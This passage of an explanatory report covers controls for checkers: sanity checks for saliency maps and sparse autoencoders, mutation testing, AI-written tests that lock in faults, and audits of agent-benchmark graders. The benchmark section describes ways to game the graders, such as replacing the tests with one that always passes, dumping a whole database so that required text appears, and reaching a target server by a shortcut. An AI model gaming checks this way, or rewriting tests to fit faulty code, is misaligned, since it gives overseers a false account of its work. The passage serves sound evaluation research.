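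They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to something that a random one would not single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy.
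- They paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to about 77% accuracy on labels that depended on only one of the two.

On all three tasks, guided backpropagation maps of the trained networks looked clearly different from those of a random network. Where there were two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the one that determined the label. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

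The testers showed example maps without similarity scores, though Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye. That warning matters less here because the testers knew beforehand which object a correct map should highlight. One clear example is also enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But the narrower finding, that the method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one on ordinary photographs, still holds.

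### Noisy maps and partly random networks

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, used each method to find the 30 most important patches in each picture, replaced these one by one with blurred copies, and recorded how far the network's score fell. The score should fall quickly if the method has found the pixels that matter. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the inputs by working back through the layers, clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test. Yet guided backpropagation and LRP had done worse than these gradient methods in tests that randomised the network's weights. Several members of the team had helped to invent LRP,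 so they have an interest in the outcome, but readers can check their explanation.

Part of it lies in the formula for SSIM. For a patch from map A and the matching patch from map B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB,

SSIM = [(2μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the patches have nothing to do with each other, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random dots each time would therefore do about as well as possible on this test, much as a checker that rejects everything catches every planted error. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain their good results.

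A tester could detect the random dots by running the method twice on the same network, because the map would change although the network had not. This test would miss a noisy gradient, which comes out the same both times. To detect that, the tester can change the image very slightly and check whether the map changes much more than it should. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used a measure called max-sensitivity for this.

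The cascade also leaves the lower layers trained while the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of a network called VGG-16, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left grass and the surface of a lake dark.

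Strong signals also tend to stay strong when weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for a single neuron with random incoming weights. It gives a group of signals at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than an equal number of signals that are at least ten times as large. In ResNet-34, a network in which signals can bypass a layer, randomising one layer left the scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original scores, so an explanation map that changed completely would misrepresent how little the network had changed.

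The argument about the lower layers does not apply at the end of the cascade, when every layer has been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map was still unchanged at that point. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the weights do, and think the test can show whether it does, but they object to using the size of the change to rank methods that pass.

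### What follows from a pass or a failure

If a method fails this test, a convincing map is no evidence that the network has learned anything, for this kind of image and this network. That is a good reason not to rely on the map when looking for faults in the network, but it does not show that the method ignores the weights on every task. Before blaming the method, the tester has to know that randomising the weights changed the network's outputs and that correct maps of the two networks would differ.

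A pass shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. Suppose a program seeded a random-number generator with the weights and used it to draw dots. Its maps would be the same each time for the same network and would change completely with any change to the weights, so it would pass every test in the table above without explaining anything. A method that has passed therefore still needs a test with a known answer, such as the one with the espresso and the baboon.

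### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study language models face a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activity. A powerful probe's success may not show that the model represents parts of speech, because the probe could learn them from its own training examples and use the model's activity only to identify the word.

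In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe memorises labels instead of reading them from the language model. They gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be class 7. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and call the difference selectivity.

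Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate but gives much better evidence about the model, because its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 26 points rather than 7. Hewitt and Liang found a case where considering selectivity changes the conclusion. In the language model ELMo, probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but were considerably more selective on the second.

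### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A probe can find only a property that somebody has thought to look for, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to discover others. At each word, a layer of a language model holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from the few nonzero entries. Researchers call each entry in the longer list a feature, or latent, and hope that it stands for a single concept, such as legal language.

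There are far too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers use a language model. It reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score would fall if the network had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each autoencoder. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write and test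 the descriptions.

| Version of the model | Weights | Vector that represents each token | Interpretability score in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained | high |
| Randomised, tokens kept | random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | trained | similar to trained |
| Fully randomised | random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | random but fixed | similar to trained |
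| Before training | as first initialised | as first initialised | similar to trained |
| Noise control | trained | new random noise at every occurrence | near chance |

In the smallest models the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The noise control has all the trained weights and scores near chance, while a network with random weights and fixed token vectors scores about as well as the trained model. This suggests that the score depends mostly on whether a word enters the network in the same form each time. A random network scrambles the token vectors but usually keeps different words distinct, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that is active on "papers" or "trainers", and such a feature is easy to describe.

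As with the digits in MNIST, the tool may be describing the random network correctly. The network does contain a feature that is active on "papers", and a description of that feature can be accurate. But a high average score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from randomised ones. They computed the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is low if the feature is active on only one token and high if its activity is spread over many. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but not in those of the randomised ones. Entropy alone would be a poor test, since it was also high in the noise control. But only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

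### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network trained and randomised part of the autoencoder. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

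For real data, the researchers recorded activity in the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on it. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline had random decoder directions that could not change during training, and another had a random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

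The table gives results for one common type, BatchTopK. To measure concept prediction, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a property of a text, such as its sentiment or programming language, from the single most informative feature. To measure fact editing, they replaced feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". An ideal edit makes the language model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

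| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. But in their own tests across two language models and several kinds of baseline, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept prediction and 20 of 30 for fact editing. For their headline figures, they also use the best baseline for each measure, although no single baseline does well on all of them.

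The fact-editing scores should be measured from about 0.5. An edit that changed nothing would average about that, because it would never change the first fact and would always preserve the others. On that scale, the random decoder keeps only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's advantage. In the nineteenth layer, even the fully trained version scored 0.51. The baselines scored about the same, but we can learn little from this about random directions, because the edits hardly worked for any of them.

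The baseline with the best editing score is also the least random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activity typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still bring a direction much closer to a feature than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting point, which rules out a close match but leaves a partial one possible. Their case is stronger when they tighten the limit to 0.95, because the available similarity drops to about 0.31 while the editing score falls only to 0.68.

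The most useful correction to a published score is in concept prediction, where a trained autoencoder scored 0.72. That is 0.22 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but only 0.08 above the random encoder's 0.64. The random encoder is the fair comparison because the classifier's inputs are the values the encoder computes, and among 73,728 random features, some will happen to correlate with almost any concept.

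### Choosing the null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain scan of a dead fish, collects many such cases and adds a small one. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised BERT and looked for components of its activity that correlated with whether a sentence was positive. Many passed p < 0.05, though the researchers expect a standard correction for the number of tests to remove them. They also trained a probe on the random network's activity, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. The correction would not remove this second result, which presumably arises because the network's activity still contains information about the words in each sentence, even with random weights.

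The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. One alternative is chance. Another, usually harder to beat, is the same method's score on random weights. A researcher can make 20 randomised networks, apply the method to each, and rank the trained network's score among theirs. If the trained network's score beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

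For some claims, a fully randomised network is too weak a control. Wood removed only the prism from Blondlot's apparatus, whereas randomising every weight removes everything the network has learned. If a finding then disappears, it depended on something the network learned, but not necessarily on the concept in question. A sentiment probe, for example, might do better on a trained network just because training made the words easier to decode.

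For other claims, a random network is too strict a baseline. It still carries information about its input, so a finding may be true even if it does no better than the random network. The result also depends on how the network is randomised. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, random networks with weights of the same typical size as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained network did. A tester who used only the untrained network as a baseline might mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learning.

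The choice of null therefore has to follow from the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to full randomisation, including random weights in one block of layers, shuffled labels and partly trained networks. Together with the experiments above, they suggest these pairings:

| Claim | What to randomise | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Training produced this structure | all weights, at their trained size | the network's design and the inputs |
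| The layers add something to the token vectors | the layers | the token vectors |
| This block of layers is responsible | that block | the other layers |
| The model, rather than the probe, holds the information | the labels the probe has to predict | the model |
| The autoencoder's encoder has learned concepts | the encoder | the model and the number of features |

Beating a null rules out only the alternative that the null represents. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them could then pass a comparison with a random network. The paper regards this as a deeper problem, and recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits and look for further experiments that could distinguish between them.

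Yona and Greenfeld's test comes closest to Wood's experiment with the prism. They trained two networks on images of digits with added shapes, where the label depended on the digit for one network and on the shape for the other. A faithful map should highlight the object that determines the label, so each network is a positive control for one object and a negative control for the other. Yona and Greenfeld knew which object mattered because they built the task themselves. Testers would seldom know which part of the input ought to matter to a network trained on ordinary photographs or text.

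## How are faults planted in a program to find out whether its tests can fail?

Programmers can plant a single known fault by changing one symbol in a copy of the program. If the copy still passes all the program's tests, they cannot detect that fault. Software engineers call this mutation testing. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed it in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, and Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, credits the original idea to his doctoral adviser, Richard Lipton.

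The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program and set aside any that fail, since a test that fails anyway says nothing about a planted fault.
2. Make a mutant with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus.
3. Run the tests on the mutant.
4. If at least one test fails, record the mutant as killed. If they all pass, record that it survived.
5. Go back to step 2 and make a different change, until there are none left to try.

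The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number made, ideally excluding mutants that behave exactly like the original program. The test suite is the checker here, so its false-pass rate on these planted errors is one minus the mutation score.

Suppose a function should accept any age of 18 or over. Its programmer tests it with 5, which it should reject, and 30, which it should accept. The table lists seven mutants of the condition "at least 18" and shows what happens to each as the programmer adds tests.

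| Condition in the mutant | Tests at 5 and 30 | Test at 18 added | Test at 17 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 18 | killed | killed | killed |
| at most 18 | killed | killed | killed |
| accept everyone | killed | killed | killed |
| accept nobody | killed | killed | killed |
| more than 18 | survives | killed | killed |
| at least 17 | survives | survives | killed |
| more than 17 | survives | survives | survives |
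| **Mutation score without "more than 17"** | **4 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

The mutant "more than 18" wrongly rejects 18-year-olds, and the programmer's two tests cannot detect this. A test at 18 kills it but not "at least 17", which needs another test. The mutant "more than 17" passes every test that the original passes, because both accept the same whole-number ages. It is an equivalent mutant, so any test it failed would also fail the original. If the function also had to handle an age of 17.5, the same change would be a real fault.

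### Equivalent mutants

If "more than 17" were left in the count, the score could not rise above 6 of 7, or 86%, however good the tests were. But a tester who labels every surviving mutant equivalent will always get 100%. The score therefore depends on identifying equivalent mutants correctly, and no program can do this in every case.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, give a short proof that, for most programming languages of interest, no automatic method can produce for every program a set of tests that kills all mutants except the equivalent ones. If such a method existed, one could find out whether a mutant was equivalent by running it and the original on those tests and checking whether their outputs always agreed. The method would thus decide whether two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general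 for those languages. For example, a mutation might alter a line that runs only after a long calculation has finished. The mutant is then equivalent if the calculation never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always predict whether a calculation will finish.

A tool can still recognise many particular cases. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes rules that Google uses to do so. For instance, Google's system does not change "size equals 0" to "size is at most 0", because the size of a collection is never negative and the change would have no effect. It also leaves alone code that stores earlier results for reuse, because removing that code makes a program slower without altering its output.

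Meta instead uses a language model to identify equivalent mutants. Foster, Gulati and Robert (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, report that 79% of the mutants their model labelled equivalent were equivalent, but that it found only 47% of all equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, remove duplicate mutants but leave equivalent ones in, on the grounds that there are usually very few. A fourth option is to keep a mutant only if someone can find a test that kills it. This excludes every equivalent mutant, but also faults that are merely hard to detect, which may be the ones a tester most needs to know about.

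### Why the changes are small

Real programs often have faults that involve several lines. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward planted only simple faults because they had observed that tests which uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. Planting only simple faults also relies on the assumption that a program by a capable author is either correct or close to a correct one, which is known as the competent programmer hypothesis.

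Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, a very restricted kind of program. Each rule in a table requires "yes", "no" or "either" for every condition and then triggers certain actions. A mutant changes one "either" to "yes" or "no". If each rule triggers a different set of actions, and a few other assumptions hold, tests that kill all these mutants also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions, however many entries differ. A table with n conditions and m rules has at most 2nm mutants, so no more than 2nm tests are needed, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. For 20 conditions and 10 rules, that is at most 400 tests instead of about a million.

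The guarantee fails if two rules may trigger the same action. In an example from Budd and colleagues with four conditions, one program acts if the first and third conditions have the same answer, and another acts if the second and fourth do. The two programs agree on eight of the 16 possible inputs. Those eight inputs kill every mutant of the first program but cannot distinguish it from the second, which is wrong on the other eight. Outside restricted classes of program, the coupling effect is an empirical claim that studies of real bugs have to test.

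### Coverage without checking

Software teams more often measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is stricter and measures whether the tests have taken both paths at each decision. The tests at 5 and 30 fully cover the age function on both measures but cannot detect that it rejects 18-year-olds. If the programmer deleted the expected answers and only called the function with 5 and 30, coverage would still be 100%, but the tests could fail only if the program crashed.

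Petrović and colleagues give an example in which a function creates an empty buffer, copies stored content into it and returns the buffer. The tests run all three lines but never check the buffer's contents. When the mutation tool deletes the line that copies the content, every test still passes.

The gap between coverage and mutation score can be very large. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, found that tests from a language model reached 100% line and branch coverage of one Java program but a mutation score of only 4%. Walczak, Tomalak and Laskowski (2025), in *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation*, compared language models with a professional developer on a small shopping-cart program. The developer's tests reached 98% branch coverage, the most possible without bypassing the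 program's normal interface, and killed 44% of the mutants. Most of the models' test suites killed about half, and many of these also had 98% coverage. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose tests killed 86–87% when it could see the full code, also with 98% coverage. With only 12 methods and hand-designed mutants, the study is weak evidence about which model is best, but it shows that test suites with identical coverage can differ by a factor of two in the share of mutants they kill.

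Low coverage is still informative, since a test cannot detect a fault in a line that it never runs.

### Making the method affordable

Mutation testing was long uncommon in industry because even a simple program has many possible mutants, and each may require running many tests. Google had about two billion lines of code in 2021 and ran more than 500 million tests a day. Petrović and colleagues describe how the company still made mutation testing routine.

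Google's system makes mutants when a developer submits a change for colleagues to review. It alters only changed lines that tests already run, and makes at most one mutant per line. Developers and reviewers then see up to seven of the surviving mutants in each changed file as comments beside the code.

Developers at first judged 85% of these mutants to be unproductive, meaning equivalent or not worth a test. For example, changing a list's initial capacity from 64 to 16 is easy to detect, but a test for it would break whenever someone harmlessly adjusted the number. Google added more than a hundred rules for skipping code, especially log messages, time limits and configuration settings. The share of productive mutants rose from 15% to 89%. By the time of the study, the system had made nearly 17 million mutants for about 777,000 changes. Tests killed 87.5% of them, and developers and reviewers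 saw about 2.1 million survivors.

Google's system skips lines that no test runs, where every mutant would survive, so the 87.5% is not a mutation score for Google's code. The company gave up on calculating an overall score, which would have taken a great deal of computing power and would not have helped a developer decide what to do next.

Making only one mutant per line can leave a gap in the tests undetected. In the age example, the first five mutants in the table each replace the comparison, and only "more than 18" survives the tests at 5 and 30. A system that picked one of the five at random would miss the gap four times out of five. Google reduces this risk by preferring kinds of change that have often survived in similar code. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), by the same team, found that when one mutant on a line survives, most others on that line usually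 survive too.

That second study examined whether developers act on the mutants they see. In projects with mutation testing, developers edited more test code when earlier reviews of the same file had shown them mutants more often. Test edits did not rise in this way in projects that measured only coverage. Developers who had seen mutants made a median of one test edit per change between submission and approval, compared with zero for developers who had seen coverage figures. Projects chose whether to take part, so keener teams may account for some of the difference.

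### Tests that an AI system derives from faulty code

Mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original program, so it assumes that the program is correct. If the program is wrong, a test may pass because its expected result is wrong too. This risk is greatest when an AI system reads a function and writes tests for it, because the code may be the system's main evidence of what the function should do.

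In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They used 145 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose and merge into a project after review. The pull requests came from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. In each one, the project's own tests had left some of the new code uncovered.

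The researchers treated the merged code as correct and made 60,780 mutants of the functions that the pull requests had changed. They discarded every mutant that the project's tests killed, because developers would probably have noticed those faults before merging. The tests killed 59% of the usable mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. To exclude equivalent mutants, they then showed a language model the correct and faulty versions of each function and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. They kept only the mutants for which it succeeded.

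For each remaining fault, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to write a test of the lines that the pull request had changed. They gave it the code from before the pull request, the faulty code and the differences between them, but never the correct code. The model had up to six rounds to revise the test until it passed on the faulty code. The researchers then ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty and the correct code.

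| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The age function can have a test of each kind. Suppose the programmer mistakenly wrote "more than 18" instead of "at least 18". A test that expects the function to accept an 18-year-old reveals the fault, and one that expects it to reject an 18-year-old enforces the fault. Both versions accept a 30-year-old, so a test that expects them to do so is weak, and one that expects a rejection is invalid.

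In one case from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser. Calling the function with its default settings then raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error, so the test passed on the faulty code and failed when the researchers restored the correct code.

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The exact shares are uncertain because pull requests differed widely. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests is 8.4% to 26.2%. But in each of the three projects, the lowest plausible share of fault-enforcing tests was above the highest plausible share of fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a test that enforced it.

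### What happens when only passing tests are kept

The usual test-generation tools keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given. If that code is faulty, they discard every fault-revealing test, along with the invalid ones, and keep the fault-enforcing and weak ones. All the remaining tests therefore pass despite the fault, a false-pass rate of 100%. By Charoosaei and colleagues' counts, fault-enforcing tests would make up 11% of the kept tests in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas.

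The fault-revealing tests appear in the table only because the researchers also kept tests that still failed after the last round of revision. The model may have written others in earlier rounds and changed them until they passed. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the rule that tests must pass from the model's tendency to treat the code as correct. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment without that rule.

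Tools follow the rule because a developer who investigated every failing test would mostly find mistakes in the tests. Only 11–14% of the tests that failed on the faulty code revealed the fault, and the others failed on the correct code too. The share that reveal a fault would be lower still in ordinary work, where many pull requests contain no fault.

The problem is older than language models. EvoSuite, a widely used automatic test generator, also takes a program's current output as the expected result. Charoosaei and colleagues cite evidence that reading faulty code makes a language model's tests worse. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risk of Coding Before Testing*, found that tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

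### How long the bad tests last

Once a fault-enforcing test is part of a project, the fault is harder to fix, because a developer who corrects the code will see the test fail and may conclude that the correction broke something.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its enforcing test through up to 49 later pull requests. They put the same fault into each later version of the project and ran the test with and without the fault. At the end, 83–91% of the tests still enforced their fault. For nearly all the others, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault, so the researchers could no longer insert it. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault, because later changes to the surrounding code made the faulty version crash.

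These figures depend heavily on the simulation's design, in which nobody could notice a fault and fix it. The same test on the same fault gives the same result until someone changes the relevant code, so the 83–91% mainly reflects how seldom developers rewrote that code during the observation period, typically four to nine months.

A more useful figure is how often the project's own later tests would have exposed the fault, which was 36% of the pairs in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The researchers also ran a deliberately harsh simulation in which up to 24 faults built up in the same project. The faults hardly ever interfered with one another's tests, and the project's tests individually caught 14–30% of them.

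### Limits of the study

The 8–17% figure applies only when the code contains a fault, the project's tests have missed it and a language model can write a test that detects it, so it is not the share of all AI-written tests that enforce faults. How often a real project meets these conditions depends on how often developers merge faulty code, which the study did not measure.

The faults were standard mutations, such as swapped comparisons and altered constants, so a test that enforces one of these faults would enforce a real defect only to the extent that the mutation resembles a real mistake. Many of the fault-revealing tests had caught obvious, unrealistic changes, so the researchers think their figure of 2.4–4.8% is probably too high.

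Nobody read the tests before the study counted them as part of the project, so the results apply to a developer who accepts whatever the model produces and do not measure what would happen on a team that reviews its tests. A reviewer might well have asked why the SciPy test expected the default settings to cause an error. Between 37% and 57% of fault-enforcing tests expected some kind of error, which may be easier for a reader to question than a slightly wrong number. The study also used only one model to write the tests. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that stronger models might enforce faults even more, because they follow instructions better, but did not test this.

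### Using surviving mutants to write better tests

Each surviving mutant points to a test that somebody could add, so a programmer can also give the survivors to a language model and have it write those tests. According to *Test vs Mutant* (2026), a tool called MuTAP was the first to do this. *Test vs Mutant* itself uses one model to write tests and another to write mutants. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), the model that writes the mutants can see the tests they have to survive.

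Wang, Xu and colleagues measured the gain from their own tool, MutGen, which uses the language model Llama 3.3. MutGen first replaces the comments in a Java program with a short summary, since comments can mislead the model. It then makes mutants with a standard tool, PITest, and adds the ones that survived or that no test reached to the prompt. After running the model's new tests, it asks the model to repair any that fail. It can repeat the cycle with the surviving mutants.

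One example is a function that checks dates. Llama tended to test it on day 0 of a month, which is invalid, and on days well inside the month, so a mutant that wrongly rejected the first day of April survived. The mutant was then included in the prompt, which pointed to 1 April as a date to test.

| Method | Mutation score, HumanEval programs | Mutation score, LeetCode programs | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
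| EvoSuite | 69.5% | 58.9% | 96–99% |
| Llama without the mutants | 77.9% | 69.9% | 96% |
| MutGen | 89.5% | 89.1% | 98% |

HumanEval is a common set of short programming problems, and LeetCode is a website of harder ones. MutGen scored 12 percentage points higher than the same model without the mutants on 104 HumanEval programs, and 19 points higher on 100 LeetCode programs. Line coverage alone would have shown a gain of only two points. Wang, Xu and colleagues removed each part of MutGen in turn and found that some of the improvement came from the summaries and repairs. PITest supplied both the mutants in the prompts and those in the final score, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of fault.

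MutGen assumes that the program is correct. If a test expects 2 and the program returns 3, the repair instructions tell the model to change the expected value to 3. If a test fails because it expects a condition to be true, the model must change it to expect false. This did no harm in the experiment, where the programs were known solutions, but on a faulty program the model would rewrite tests that had revealed a fault so that they passed only if the fault remained.

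Requiring a high mutation score can have the same effect even without the repairs. Suppose again that the programmer has written "more than 18" by mistake. The correct condition, "at least 18", is then one of the mutants, and the only test that can kill it expects the function to reject an 18-year-old. A model can therefore reach a perfect mutation score on this function only by including a test that requires the fault. The score measures how thoroughly the tests check for the program's present behaviour, so it is good evidence about the tests only if their expected results are right.

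Those results have to come from somewhere other than the code, such as a specification, the description of the pull request or a person who knows what the program is for. Foster and colleagues describe a system at Meta that plants privacy faults in the company's Android apps and writes tests to catch the ones that existing tests miss. From 10,795 classes (units of code), it made 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. In trials with the teams behind Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers reviewed the tests, accepted 73% of them and judged 36% relevant to privacy. An engineer's approval provides a check independent of the code's output, though it does not prove that an expected value is correct.

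## Do automatic graders of AI answers reject empty and plainly wrong ones?

A test suite is one of several kinds of program that grade the work of AI systems without a human. An answer matcher compares a reply with an answer key. A proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A model judge is a language model that marks a reply right or wrong. Developers use these graders to score AI systems on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and to train the systems by rewarding replies that pass.

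The easiest planted error to make is an empty reply, since nobody has to write it and it is almost always clearly wrong. Some graders need other simple controls, such as a reply that lists every possible answer, an answer to a different question, or a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other.

### Agents that do nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools. Five test programming and database work (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench). The others are Cybench for cybersecurity, GAIA for general assistance, τ-bench for dealing with customers, WebArena for using websites and OSWorld for operating computers.

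τ-bench tests how agents handle customers' requests, and 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. For these tasks, the grader checks that the database is unchanged and requires no particular text in the reply, so an agent that stops immediately passes all of them. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent built on the language model GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks.

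A competent agent would earn the same 38%, because leaving the database alone was the right outcome, so the flaw does not add 38 points to every score. But it makes low scores very hard to interpret. It also defeats τ-bench's stricter measure, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at a task. A real agent's score usually falls as the number of attempts rises, while the agent that does nothing stays at 38%.

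Some questions in WebArena have no answer, and the model judge accepted empty replies to them. Doing nothing scored 4.4% on WebArena. It scored 0% on BIRD, which asks for database queries, as it should.

Zhu and colleagues also tried agents that do something useless. One that printed the whole database scored 40% on τ-bench's airline tasks, because the grader checks whether the required text appears anywhere in the reply. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks. KernelBench compares a program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs, but for some tasks the correct output is the same whatever the input. One task takes the average of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into positive numbers adding up to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a program that returned 1/n without computing the softmax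 would pass.

For the audit, the team used its own Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which it had drawn up from a survey of 17 benchmarks, faults that others had reported and its members' experience. The checklist's three parts cover whether a task requires the ability in question, whether the grader passes exactly the successful attempts, and whether the benchmark's authors report its weaknesses. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults of the first sort, seven had faults in grading, and all ten fell short in reporting. Several checks on the list are controls in the sense used here:

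- Run a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, and publish its score.
- Provide an automatic solver that is known to succeed, as a positive control.
- Make sure that guessing, or listing every possible answer, cannot pass.
- Keep the tests and the answer key out of the agent's reach.
- Investigate odd results in trial runs, such as success on hard tasks only.

Only GAIA reported a result for anything like a trivial agent, a search engine. The last check proved useful when the team was revising CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. Agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack, and the team found that the agents could reach the target server by a shortcut.

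### Answer keys and unit tests

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the graders used to train language models. They report that answer matchers err mostly by rejecting right answers, for instance when the key has "1/2" and the reply has "0.5". In a study by Cai and colleagues, a matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that matchers accepted 86–93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science.

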